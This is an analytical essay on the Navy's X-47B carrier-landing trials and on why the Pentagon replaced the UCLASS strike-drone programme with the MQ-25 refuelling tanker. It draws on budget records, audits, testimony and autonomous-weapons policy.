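# The X-47B Carrier Landing and the Navy's Turn from Strike Drone to Tanker

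## The aircraft, the programmes and the disputed question

The X-47B is a tailless uncrewed jet, about as big as a fighter, that the American defence company Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy. Only two exist. They flew between 2011 and 2015 in a programme called the Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration (UCAS-D), which was meant to test whether such an aircraft could operate from a carrier. In July 2013 one of them landed on the USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia without anyone steering it remotely. It was an arrested landing, in which the aircraft's hook catches a wire stretched across the deck.

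The Navy planned to follow the tests with an operational drone that would scout for targets and attack them. It called this project Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike, or UCLASS. In its February 2016 budget proposal, the Pentagon replaced UCLASS with an uncrewed tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight. Boeing builds the tanker as the MQ-25.

Why the Navy changed course is still disputed, and part of the dispute depends on what is meant by "autonomy". The X-47B had flight autonomy, meaning that software flew, landed and refuelled it without a person at the controls. Combat autonomy means that software carries out combat tasks, which at the extreme includes choosing and attacking targets without a human decision. Some writers see the Navy's choice of a tanker as a sign that the military resisted combat autonomy, while others attribute it to the familiar problems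 of tight budgets and an unsettled mission.

### Why the Navy wanted range

A carrier contributes to an air campaign only if its jets can reach the target and return. The usual measure is combat radius, which is how far an aircraft can fly out with its weapons, do its task and return without refuelling. *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling drone*, published in Aerospace America in 2016, put the combat radius of the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, the Navy's main strike fighter, at about 930 km and that of the F-35C, the stealth fighter then due to join it, at about 1,110 km. China's DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile has a range of 1,850 km. If a carrier stays out of range of a DF-21D launcher on the coast, its Super Hornets have to turn back about 920 km short of the launcher and its F-35Cs about 740 km short.

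This arithmetic is rough, because a launcher further inland reaches less far out to sea, and the missile's full range matters only if someone can find and track a moving ship at that distance. The magazine's figure of 3,890 km for the X-47B is a total range, not a combat radius, so the aircraft could fly out a little over 1,900 km at best and return, barely more than the missile's range. Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected a combat radius of more than 2,780 km from an aircraft developed along the same lines.

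The fullest version of the range argument predates the landing. In *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program*, Ehrhard and Work (2007) argued that carriers had been losing reach since the 1980s, when F-14 fighters and A-6 bombers could strike together at about 600 nautical miles (1,110 km). The Navy then brought in early F/A-18s, which had a much shorter range, and lost its planned stealth bomber, the A-12, after a disastrous development effort. The lost range mattered little while no enemy could threaten a carrier, but they wrote that China was developing ballistic missiles with manoeuvring anti-ship warheads, along with submarines and cruise missiles, to keep American carriers at a distance. Their ranges for the two fighters, 475 and 650 nautical miles (880 and 1,200 km), differ slightly from the magazine's, but not enough to affect the argument.

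Ehrhard and Work wanted a stealthy drone that could strike 1,500 nautical miles (2,780 km) from the ship without refuelling, but they cared just as much about endurance. A fighter crew is worn out after roughly ten hours, whereas a drone refuelled in the air could fly for 50 to 100. In their example, a carrier leaving Pearl Harbor launches drones towards the Taiwan Strait, 4,450 nautical miles away. The drones refuel twice on the way, arrive after about ten hours, and can patrol for five more before they need fuel again. Ehrhard and Work were projecting the performance of an aircraft that nobody had built, and they were urging Congress to pay for it.

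The shortfall in range was nonetheless real, but it did not clearly call for a strike drone, because a tanker can also extend the reach of an air wing, the group of aircraft that a carrier takes to sea. During the war in Afghanistan, as Ehrhard and Work themselves recount, Navy jets flew up to 900 nautical miles (1,670 km) to their targets by refuelling from the Air Force's land-based tankers. A better carrier-based tanker could recover some of the missing range for crewed jets, but it could not extend the ten-hour limit on their pilots.

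### From a DARPA proposal to the X-47B

The X-47B grew out of work that the Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 1999 on an uncrewed combat aircraft for carriers. The Air Force already had a separate project with DARPA. According to *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), a doctoral dissertation by an Air Force officer, DARPA proposed the Navy project to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, on the model of the Air Force's, and it did not grow out of a stated military requirement.

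The first plans were for an aircraft with a narrow role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015), it would slip into protected airspace and identify targets for crewed jets to attack. Northrop Grumman received a $2.3 million contract in June 2000, and its small test aircraft, the X-47A, first flew in February 2003.

By then the Secretary of Defense's office had ordered the two services to merge their projects. The order, issued on 31 December 2002, created the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, or J-UCAS. Its aircraft were meant to do far more, including attacks on air defences, electronic jamming, precision strikes and surveillance, all deep inside defended territory. Grant gives the goals as a combat radius of 1,500 nautical miles, a payload of 4,500 pounds (about 2,040 kg) and the ability to circle for two hours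 over a target 1,000 miles away.

J-UCAS lasted about three years. The Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2006, a periodic statement of Pentagon strategy, ended it. The Air Force was to start on a new bomber, and the Navy was to develop a longer-range carrier drone that could be refuelled in the air. At least on paper, the Pentagon remained committed to uncrewed aircraft. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (Weatherington, 2006), a Pentagon briefing on the review, listed a goal of making about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force uncrewed.

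The Navy's new effort kept most of the J-UCAS ambitions for the long term but began with a much smaller step, UCAS-D. In *Navy Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration*, the programme manager, Captain Rich Brasel (2006), told an industry audience that the system was "not intended for operational use". One of his slides showed four circles, for carrier suitability, long endurance, a low radar signature and mission systems such as sensors. According to the slide, the technology to make all four overlap did not yet exist. UCAS-D would address carrier suitability, using an airframe with a stealthy shape.

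Boeing and Northrop Grumman both bid in April 2007. In August the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a six-year, $635.8 million contract to build and test two X-47Bs. The aircraft had weapons bays, but the first lacked its stealth coating and some mission systems so that the team could concentrate on operating from a ship. UCAS-D cost the Navy more than $1.4 billion in total, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

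### How a weapon gets from a test to the fleet

A demonstrator such as the X-47B tests whether a technology works. To buy a weapon for regular service, the Pentagon must also take it through three parallel processes, for requirements, development and funding, any of which can stop it.

A requirement begins with a gap, something the forces need to do but cannot. A service, a regional commander or the joint staff presents the case to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC). The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs the council, and each service has at least one four-star officer on it. If the council agrees, it approves an Initial Capabilities Document, which establishes the need without settling on a design. The Capability Development Document comes later and specifies what the weapon must be able to do. The Chief of Naval Operations signed the one for UCLASS, so the Navy's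 own staff had considerable influence over the details.

Development then passes through three reviews. At Milestone A, officials decide whether to fund maturing the technology. Before full development, the service issues a request for proposals, which tells companies what to design and lets them compete. Milestone B starts full development, and Milestone C starts early production. For the largest programmes, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who answers to the Secretary of Defense, can make the decision.

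Milestone B is the most important milestone for outside oversight. According to GAO, from that point a major programme must have approved requirements, an independent cost estimate and a baseline for cost, schedule and performance. It must also report regularly to Congress and give notice if its unit cost exceeds legal limits.

The defence budget follows a yearly cycle. By the end of July each service proposes how to divide its funds among its programmes. The Secretary's office adjusts the proposals and combines them into a single defence request, which the President sends to Congress in February as part of the budget. Congress can cut a programme, add to it, or attach conditions that the Pentagon must meet before spending, but it cannot easily make a service want an aircraft.

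Most of this process did not apply to UCAS-D. The Congressional Research Service notes that it had no requirements of its own because it was part of a larger development effort. The Navy never had to show that the fleet needed the X-47B, and a perfect test record would not have led to an order for more. "The Navy changed course" is also shorthand, because the Secretary's office and the JROC had their own say over what UCLASS would be. Officers who disliked the idea of a strike drone could work against it through the Navy's drafting and budget proposals, but an explanation based on naval aviators' attitudes has to show how those attitudes influenced the decision.

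### Two programmes and two endings

The X-47B and UCLASS were separate programmes, but popular accounts often treat them as one, as if the Navy had landed a combat drone on a carrier and then turned it into a tanker. Keven Gambold, a drone consultant and former commander of a Predator squadron, came close to this when he told Aerospace America that the switch was like designing a Formula 1 car, getting it nearly ready to race, and then buying a scooter.

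The X-47B completed its programme's test objectives in April 2015, when it took fuel from a tanker in flight. The Navy put both aircraft into storage that July.

UCLASS was a separate programme. The Navy asked industry for information in March 2010, before the X-47B had flown, and the JROC approved the need for a surveillance and strike aircraft in June 2011. In August 2013, four companies, including Northrop Grumman, received $15 million each for preliminary designs. The required capabilities changed more than once, and Grant records that the Navy never held a Milestone A review or awarded a contract to develop the aircraft. No UCLASS aircraft existed when the programme ended. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) reports that, after a 2015 review, the Defense Department restructured UCLASS into the tanker programme in its fiscal 2017 budget request.

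The two programmes were connected, since UCLASS was supposed to turn what the Navy had learned from its earlier drone work into something it could use at sea. But the X-47B was a test bed, not an early production model. A Defense Department official cited anonymously by Aerospace America said that its flight systems were at least ten years old by 2016 and that its design as a test bed made it inefficient for other jobs. Brasel had publicly made the same distinction between a test bed and a production aircraft ten years earlier, which suggests that the official's explanation was not invented after the event.

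The Navy's decision to retire the aircraft drew objections months before UCLASS ended. Scharre (2015), in *Protect the X-47B to safeguard innovation*, complained that the two jets had cost $800 million and used only 20 percent of their service life. He compared the plan to put them in a museum to the Wright brothers burning their aeroplane after its first flight. A companion commentary from CNAS (2015) argued that the Navy should be testing harder, because potential enemies were building weapons to keep American forces at a distance. The Navy answered that the demonstration plan was complete, and Scharre replied that this was only because the Navy had decided to stop.

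He had a point, because the Navy had found another $63 million in 2014 for work beyond the original demonstration, so it could clearly move the end date. The unused flight hours show that the Navy could have done more testing without buying new airframes, but not that it gave up a usable weapon, and neither commentary based its argument on that claim. The aircraft went into storage for possible later use.

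### The rival explanations

There are four explanations for the end of UCLASS. The first is that carrier aviators, and the admirals who rose from their ranks, did not want a drone taking over missions that belonged to crewed jets. The second is that the Navy could not afford a stealthy strike drone while it was also buying crewed stealth fighters. The third comes from GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* of May 2015, which traced the programme's delays to a disagreement over whether the drone should be mainly for surveillance or mainly for strikes. The fourth is that the technology was immature. The official who spoke to Aerospace America said that strike missions would need extensive advances in autonomous flight and machine learning.

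## What the flight trials showed

The Navy published detailed accounts of the X-47B's trials, which help show whether the technology was ready. Between May 2013 and April 2015 the aircraft landed on two carriers, flew among crewed jets and refuelled in the air. It also broke off a few landing attempts, and nobody tested it on combat tasks.

### How the landing system worked

A pilot landing on a carrier flies mostly by eye. A landing signal officer, who is also a pilot, stands near the stern and guides the aircraft in by radio and coloured lights. The X-47B could not reliably respond to voices or lights, so engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) linked the aircraft, its operator, the landing signal officer, the control tower and the ship's air traffic controllers through one digital network. According to NAVAIR's *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower*, the landing signal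 officer's equipment communicated directly with the aircraft.

The aircraft also had to find a moving deck. The aircraft and the ship both carried precision GPS receivers, and the aircraft's software steered by its position relative to the ship instead of by fixed coordinates. Relative positioning is more accurate than ordinary satellite navigation because two receivers close together have similar signal errors, which largely cancel out when the software subtracts one position from the other.

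The Navy first tried the system on a crewed aircraft. In July 2011 an F/A-18D carrying the X-47B's avionics and software landed on the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, with a pilot aboard for safety. By July 2013 the X-47B had made more than 160 approaches and six arrested landings at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, according to NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline*. It had also made touch-and-go landings on the George H.W. Bush, touching the deck and taking off again without catching a wire. NAVAIR's *X-47B accomplishes first ever carrier touch-and-go aboard CVN 77*, issued in May 2013 before the X-47B had made an arrested landing at sea, described these touchdowns as the programme's most significant technical advance.

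That year's automatic federal budget cuts and the carriers' other commitments ruled out extra test periods at sea. The programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, said his team ended up counting its test time in minutes.

### The landings of 10 July 2013

On 10 July the X-47B known as Salty Dog 502 took off from Patuxent River, and an operator aboard the George H.W. Bush took control of it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *X-47B unmanned fighter drone lands on carrier*. The operator directed and monitored the flight but did not steer the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that after a 35-minute transit, the X-47B made a high pass over the ship with a Super Hornet on either side, then joined the circuit that crewed jets fly before landing.

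The landing officer, Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds, took charge of the approach a little more than a mile from the ship. *Talking to No One* (Tucker, 2013) describes the exchange that followed. The operator made the radio call that a pilot normally makes on final approach. Reynolds acknowledged it and pressed the switch that signals permission to land, which sent the X-47B a digital message. Without that message, the aircraft would have broken off its approach at 200 feet (61 m) above the water and gone round again. Others on the ship could also order a wave-off, and the aircraft could start one itself, but in the last three and a half seconds the system blocked those wave-offs and only Reynolds could still stop the landing.

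The X-47B's hook caught the third wire. The aircraft slowed from about 145 knots (270 km/h) to a stop in less than 350 feet (107 m), according to NAVAIR's *Unmanned X-47B makes historic landing aboard USS George H.W. Bush*. Software did all the steering, but a person had to consent to the landing and could cancel it.

The crew launched the aircraft by catapult, and it landed again. After another launch, it was about four miles out on its next approach when one of its three navigation computers failed. The computers constantly check one another. Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who oversaw the programme, explained in Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) that when two of them detected the fault in the third, the aircraft pulled up and waited for instructions. The test team abandoned a third landing and sent the aircraft to a NASA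 airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia.

Accounts of the diversion differ. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) reported that the aircraft "was told to abort", but in Defense Daily the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, credited the aircraft with both finding the problem and heading to another airfield. In Winter's account, the most detailed, the software broke off the approach and people chose the destination.

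The fault occurred on the same day and in the same aircraft as the two landings, but after the aircraft had taken off again following the second landing. Some accounts leave this unclear. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* confirms that Salty Dog 502 made both landings and diverted on its third attempt. NAVAIR counted three catapult launches at sea by then, one of them in May, so two took place on 10 July.

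Another attempt failed on 15 July. The second aircraft, Salty Dog 501, set out to collect more landing data but returned to Patuxent River with a fault in its test instruments, according to the Navy's statement in HRANA's *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts*, a repost of a POLITICO report. NAVAIR's summary of the 2013 trials on the Bush lists 16 approaches: five planned wave-off tests, nine touch-and-goes and two arrested landings. These account for all 16, so the total leaves out the approach that Salty Dog 502 broke off. Two landings in four attempts is a modest record, although the safety system worked as intended when the computer failed.

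### The seven-centimetre claim

The X-47B made seven carrier landings in 2013. Aerospace America wrote that it caught the third wire each time and always touched down within seven centimetres of its target, but Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B's First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013) reported that the second landing on 10 July caught the second wire. The wires are several metres apart, so the two landings that day cannot both have come within seven centimetres of the same point unless the hook bounced over a wire.

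The geometry also makes the figure doubtful. Commander Matt Pothier, who ran the Navy's school for landing officers, told Tucker that an aircraft approaching the Bush correctly descends at 3.5 degrees, crosses the stern at a height of 12.5 feet and touches its hook down 205 feet beyond it. At that angle, an aircraft that is one foot (30 cm) too high lands about 16 feet (5 m) too far down the deck. To land within seven centimetres, it would have to get its height right to about four millimetres, above a ship that is rising and falling.

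After the first arrested landing ashore, Northrop Grumman's programme manager, Carl Johnson, made the more modest claim that the aircraft landed "within a few feet of its predicted path" (Al Defaiya, *Historic Fly-In Arrested Landing for X-47B*, 2013). Seven centimetres might be its sideways error, but the magazine did not say so, and a few feet is the safer figure.

### The later trials

In November 2013 the Navy took both aircraft to the USS Theodore Roosevelt to test them in stronger winds, between 28 and 36 knots. The team wanted to see how the disturbed air behind the ship's superstructure affected the X-47B, and how its actual touchdown points compared with the planned ones. USNI News (2013) reported from the ship that a communications fault on 10 November prevented the controllers from raising the engine above idle. They launched the aircraft about two hours later.

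NAVAIR's *Navy X-47B Unmanned Combat Air System completes carrier tests* (2013) reported 26 touchdowns, of which 21 were touch-and-goes and five were arrested landings. It also reported seven wave-offs, five ordered by people and two initiated by the aircraft. NAVAIR did not explain the two initiated by the aircraft, which could have been planned tests or responses to real problems.

The X-47B returned to the Theodore Roosevelt in August 2014 and shared the landing circuit with crewed aircraft for the first time. An automatic wing-fold and a new hook-retraction system let it keep to the Navy's desired 90-second interval between aircraft. NAVAIR's *X-47B achieves new set of firsts aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt* listed four more arrested landings and nine touch-and-goes. The night tests that week covered only taxiing and handling on deck.

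By the Navy's figures, the X-47B made 50 touchdowns on carriers, including 11 arrested landings, with no reported accidents. The system worked, but 50 touchdowns are too few to show how safe it would be in daily use. If every touchdown carried the same independent risk, then at the 95 percent confidence level, 50 without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate as high as almost 6 percent per touchdown. The landings ashore and thousands of simulated ones give reason to expect a much lower rate, though they could not reproduce everything that happens at sea.

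The Navy nearly ran the refuelling trial without the X-47B, having planned to use a business jet instead. On 22 April 2015 the X-47B used relative GPS to meet a tanker over the Chesapeake Bay. It then used a camera to track the drogue, a basket on the end of the tanker's hose, and steered its probe into it. Aviation Week counted five such connections that month and reported that the aircraft stayed attached for more than 11 minutes on 22 April. It took on over 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) of fuel, according to NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight*. The trial went a step beyond the carrier landings because the aircraft was responding to what its camera detected, although the drogue was a familiar object on a cooperating aircraft.

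### What nobody tested

Roger Connor, a specialist in uncrewed aircraft at the National Air and Space Museum, pointed out in 2015 that the X-47B programme had included no weapons or surveillance tests. It therefore could not show whether such an aircraft would survive modern air defences, or which missions would suit it. The X-47B never released a weapon, and the first aircraft had no stealth coating. Northrop Grumman's *UCAS D Data Sheet* describes the two jets as "low-observable relevant", which is a weaker claim than stealth.

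The trials did test how a stealthy shape flies. AIN (2010) noted that the lack of a tail made the approach harder to control, and that the Navy had not flown a tailless aircraft from carriers since the era of early jets such as the Cutlass and Skyray.

Carrier landing is among the hardest things a pilot does, but it suits software better than combat does. The ship transmits its position, people on deck confirm that the aircraft may land, and there is one correct place to touch down. In combat, an enemy missile launcher may be hidden or moving, and the enemy may jam the communications on which the X-47B depended. Connor judged that striking mobile or camouflaged targets would take substantial advances in artificial intelligence and sensors. Releasing a weapon was a smaller problem, and he noted that an X-45A drone, built by Boeing for DARPA and the Air Force, had already fired one autonomously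 in a test.

### The dispute over maturity

Soon after the Pentagon dropped UCLASS, *Innovation Lost*, a National Defense University paper by Turner and Wickert, called the technology the program needed "proven and mature". They cited more than fifteen years of work and over $1 billion spent on UCAS-D. They argue by elimination, ruling out first immature technology and then the lack of a route from research into procurement, and conclude that the Navy bureaucracy's resistance must explain the outcome. This argument fails if the technology was not ready for the planned mission. Grant also assumed the technology was mature when he asked why the services had not adopted their most capable drones.

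Turner and Wickert's own forecast of how military drones would develop is a reason to doubt that the technology was ready in 2016. They suggested that the more demanding aims of UCLASS might become achievable over the next two decades.

The Pentagon official who told Aerospace America that strike missions needed extensive advances in autonomy was anonymous and was defending a decision. But Connor had reached a similar view the year before, when UCLASS was still active. Winter's comments in November 2013 suggest otherwise, since he said the remaining technical concerns for UCLASS were with the carrier's digital systems and the control network, not the aircraft. But by then the JROC had lowered the requirement to a drone for permissive airspace, where aircraft face little threat.

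Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different aircraft. The trials gave good evidence that the Navy could operate a large drone from a carrier, and Predators and Reapers had long fired missiles on human command. But nobody had shown that a drone could hunt moving targets in airspace defended by modern missiles and fighters.

### How much combat autonomy the Navy wanted

Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the Navy, said that UCLASS would become "an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in a contested environment". Navy officials also called the X-47B autonomous when an operator was directing it from the ship, so the word may have described only how UCLASS would fly, rather than an ability to pick its own targets. When the JROC approved the programme in June 2011, it asked for a "persistent, survivable" aircraft for surveillance and precision strike, a description that doesn't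 specify who would choose the targets. Connor called the planned aircraft fully autonomous but cited no requirement that it attack without human approval.

No public document on UCLASS appears to contain a requirement for attacks without a human decision. The Navy classified its April 2014 draft request for proposals, so a secret requirement is possible, but it would have faced restrictions under a Pentagon policy already in force.

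The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, set out that policy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban weapons that select their own targets, but it made most of them harder to approve.

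Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected, could go through the normal process. Human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks could also do so if they did not select people as targets, as could some non-lethal systems such as jammers. Other autonomous weapons needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before entering service. UCLASS would have needed this approval only if it had been designed to choose its own targets, but the programme ended before formal development.

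The directive also covered lost communications, which an enemy could cause by jamming. An armed drone that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. It could still bomb a preselected fixed site, but it could not attack a mobile launcher it found on its own unless the three officials had approved such a design. That would have limited the drone in the airspace where its supporters most wanted it. Even so, the official who explained the switch to Aerospace America blamed money, time and technology, and did not mention the directive.

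The 2012 text still applied when UCLASS ended. The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a version that Human Rights Watch (2023) did not consider radically different. People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Aviators and admirals may well have opposed a drone that would take strike missions from crewed jets. But no public requirement called for it to attack without a human decision, so people might still have chosen its targets. Any resistance may therefore have been to an uncrewed aircraft taking those missions, rather than to a machine choosing its own targets.

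## What the requirements and budget records show

The JROC approved a strike drone in 2011, but by the end of 2012 the plan was for a lightly armed surveillance aircraft. The Pentagon chose a tanker more than three years later. The main requirements documents are classified, but budget papers, audits and testimony show the order of events and, in most cases, who wanted each change.

### From contested to permissive airspace

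The Navy first described UCLASS as a way to operate where an enemy had modern air defences and anti-ship missiles. The Congressional Research Service classifies the June 2011 requirement as one for "highly contested" airspace. But cost was a constraint from the start. In its June 2011 memorandum, the JROC directed the Navy to weigh endurance, payload, speed, sensors and survivability against cost to keep the aircraft affordable, according to the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), a research budget document.

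In December 2012 the JROC issued two more memoranda that heavily favoured surveillance in permissive airspace. Turner and Wickert write that the change, made at the Navy's request, cut the payload from about 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) to 1,000 pounds (450 kg). The missions now included counter-terrorism. Dyke Weatherington, who had given the Pentagon's 2006 briefing on combat drones, attributed the loss of strike capability to "fiscal realities".

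The Navy sent companies a draft request for proposals in April 2014. Rear Admiral Winter said the aim was to keep two surveillance patrols going around the clock over uncontested airspace, with a light strike capability for targets found along the way. According to an article posted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, the drone had to carry at least one 500-pound bomb on a 14-hour mission.

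In February 2012 the Navy expected to award a contract for the aircraft in spring 2013. Three years later it expected to do so in early 2017, and the earliest date for having a drone on a carrier had slipped from 2020 to 2022. GAO attributed the later delays to the argument over surveillance and strike. Turner and Wickert suspect that the Navy was also delaying on purpose while it tried to win Congress's support, but they cite no evidence.

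During the delay, surveillance remained the easier option to pursue because the four companies had based their preliminary designs on that requirement. GAO warned that a return to strike would probably require the Navy to reconsider the designs, the technology and the funding.

### The cost cap and the 14-hour flight

The JROC had made affordability the top priority, and the Navy turned this into a formal requirement. The aircraft needed to maintain one patrol 600 nautical miles (1,110 km) from the carrier could cost no more than $150 million to produce, excluding development. Turner and Wickert assume that two aircraft could cover a patrol for 24 hours, which would allow $75 million for each, or $50 million if it took three. Although they blame the Navy's bureaucracy for the outcome, they concede that a drone meeting the original requirement would have been about as hard to detect on radar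 as crewed stealth fighters that cost substantially more.

The Navy also wanted the drone to fly for 14 hours without refuelling. A carrier normally operates aircraft for about 12 hours a day, so a drone launched just before the deck closes must stay in the air for the roughly 12 hours until it reopens, and the requirement adds a margin of about two hours.

Martinage (2014), in *Statement Before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces*, argued that within the size limit set by the deck, a designer can reach 14 hours of flight only by changing the aircraft's shape and the path of air through its engine. Those changes make the aircraft easier to detect and leave less room for weapons. Extra fuel tanks in the bomb bay would add a few hours but use up the space for bombs. Hanging bombs under the wings would shorten the flight and make the aircraft more visible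 to radar.

Martinage, a former senior Navy official then at CSBA, proposed 8 to 10 hours instead. He estimated that such an aircraft could carry up to 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) of weapons internally and have a combat radius of 1,700 to 2,000 nautical miles (3,150 to 3,700 km), about three times that of the Navy's crewed fighters. It could stay up for 24 to 48 hours with refuelling in the air. He also thought the Navy's version was redundant, because the service was already buying more than 60 Triton surveillance drones, which fly from land.

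Martinage's alternative relied on tankers, usually the Air Force's, for its longest missions. The Navy's requirement avoided that dependence but meant less stealth and payload. The X-47B took on fuel in flight the following April, showing that his approach was at least technically possible.

The cost of the alternative is harder to judge. Martinage said that stealth was mostly a matter of shape and not a main driver of an aircraft's price. The Pentagon official who spoke anonymously to Aerospace America called stealth extremely expensive. Neither gave a figure. GAO thought a version built mainly for strike could be more demanding and costly, but even the cheaper drone needed more money than the Navy expected to budget. In September 2013, after the JROC had relaxed the requirement, GAO reported that the Navy needed an estimated $3.7 billion through fiscal 2020 to develop and field between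 6 and 24 aircraft.

### Congress and the promise of later upgrades

Members of Congress who followed the programme wanted the more capable aircraft. Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on seapower, said the planned drone would not address the threats that had led the Navy to want one. In March 2015 Senator John McCain, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the Navy's approach "strategically misguided" in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. He wanted a drone that could carry 4,000 pounds of weapons and operate against medium to high threats.

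The Navy replied that it could begin with a simpler aircraft and improve it. Winter said the design would not rule out later growth into contested airspace, and Navy Secretary Mabus still described precision strike there as the eventual aim. Martinage called this largely an illusion. The Navy could replace sensors and software later, but it could not easily reshape the airframe or enlarge its weapons bay. GAO's warning that the Navy might have to redo much of the preliminary design work supports him, since an easy upgrade would not require that.

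Congress backed its objections by giving UCLASS more than three times what the Navy had requested for fiscal 2016. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) requested $134.7 million, and the programme received $434.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Carrier-based unmanned jet* (2016). The defence authorisation act for that year also directed the Navy to develop a drone that could penetrate defended airspace and refuel in flight.

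A year earlier, the Navy had planned to request $668.7 million for 2016, but it cut that by $534 million while the Pentagon reviewed its surveillance aircraft. Congress's increase restored just over half of the cut. This was more than the Navy had requested, but one year's addition did not pay for a stealth aircraft that would take a decade or more to develop and buy.

### Robert Work's decision

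The Pentagon's review ended with the Office of the Secretary of Defense directing the Navy in January 2016 to pursue a tanker, according to GAO's *Navy Unmanned Aerial Refueling System* (2017). The public learned of the decision the following month. It surprised even the congressional committees that handled the defence budget, a congressional aide told Aerospace America. Defense News' *US Navy's Unmanned Jet Could Be a Tanker* (2016) noted that Congress had not mentioned any need for an uncrewed tanker.

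Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, later told Aerospace America that he had made the decision in late 2015, in coordination with the Navy. After six years of debate, he said, three groups still wanted different aircraft:

- One group wanted a very expensive stealth drone that could strike deep inside defended territory.
- The Obama White House wanted a less stealthy aircraft with even longer range, for hunting terrorists.
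- The Navy wanted a drone to watch the area around the carrier, without integrating it into the operations of crewed aircraft.

Work asked members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Navy and Pentagon officials what the fleet needed, and they answered "stealth". When he asked how quickly they could develop a drone at least as stealthy as the F-35C, they said it would take longer than speeding up purchases of the F-35C itself. He chose the crewed fighter for stealth and an uncrewed tanker to support it, partly because Super Hornets were refuelling other jets when they could have been flying combat missions. The tanker would also give the Navy experience with drones on carriers, so it could move to more uncrewed aircraft if it later had the money.

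Work's support for combat drones makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon simply disliked them. He co-wrote the 2007 report that urged Congress to pay for one, and he said in the interview that a stealthy strike drone would still be good to have. He was also defending his own decision after the event. But Martinage, a critic of the programme, had described the Navy's preference in much the same way in 2014, before anyone had chosen a tanker. By both accounts, the Navy's first choice was a surveillance drone.

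Work's framing of the question favoured the F-35C, because an aircraft already in production will nearly always arrive sooner than one nobody has designed. He also left out endurance, which he had valued as highly as range in 2007 and which a crewed jet could not match even with a tanker.

His statement that there was no money also needs qualifying. U.S. Naval Institute's *We Won't Be Launching Sharks with Lasers on Their Foreheads* (2016) quoted a news report that the same budget included more Super Hornets and faster F-35 purchases. So the Pentagon could pay for more combat aircraft and chose crewed ones. Turner and Wickert treat this as a sign that the Navy preferred its traditional missions. Work answered that the Navy needed stealth quickly, and that cancelling the F-35C to pay for a drone would have delayed it. Soon after the announcement, Forbes accepted that costs ruled out the more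 ambitious drone for the time being.

The need for a tanker predated the decision to pursue one. AIN's *GAO* (2017) cites a GAO timeline in which the Navy identified a need for carrier-based refuelling in 2000. But the JROC did not approve the tanker's detailed requirements until July 2017, a year and a half after the Secretary's office had ordered the Navy to pursue a tanker.

### How much the switch saved

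A Navy spokesman told Aerospace America that the tanker would cost $1 billion less than UCLASS. That comparison used more than $3 billion for UCLASS through fiscal 2022 and more than $2 billion for the tanker through fiscal 2021, so the UCLASS figure covered an extra year.

In 2015 GAO put the planned investment at $3 billion or more through fiscal 2020. That figure probably included money from before 2017, the year the tanker's total starts, because the Navy's February 2015 budget plan reaches $3 billion only with the roughly $800 million for 2016 and earlier.

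Comparing the two plans over the four years that both cover is fairer. The UCLASS figures below come from the Navy's February 2015 budget document, and the tanker figures come from GAO's March 2016 report.

| Fiscal year | UCLASS plan ($ million) | Tanker plan ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 326 | 89 |
| 2018 | 510 | 349 |
| 2019 | 728 | 544 |
| 2020 | 842 | 646 |
| Total | 2,406 | 1,628 |

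On these figures, the switch saved $778 million, or about a third. Part of that was delayed spending, since $237 million of the difference fell in 2017, when work on the tanker was only beginning. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) records that the remaining UCLASS funding in the five-year plan moved to the tanker programme.

Turner and Wickert observe that the tanker's budget was close to what the Navy had planned for UCLASS in 2011. Budget documents support this. The Navy planned in February 2012 to spend $2.33 billion on UCLASS over five years, and in 2016 to spend $2.16 billion on the tanker over the same length of time, not adjusted for inflation. These similar budgets don't show that the Navy could have had a stealthy strike drone for the price of a tanker, because by 2013 the estimate for a less ambitious aircraft already exceeded what the Navy expected to spend.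 The Navy's planned spending stayed fairly steady while it lowered its expectations of what the money would buy.

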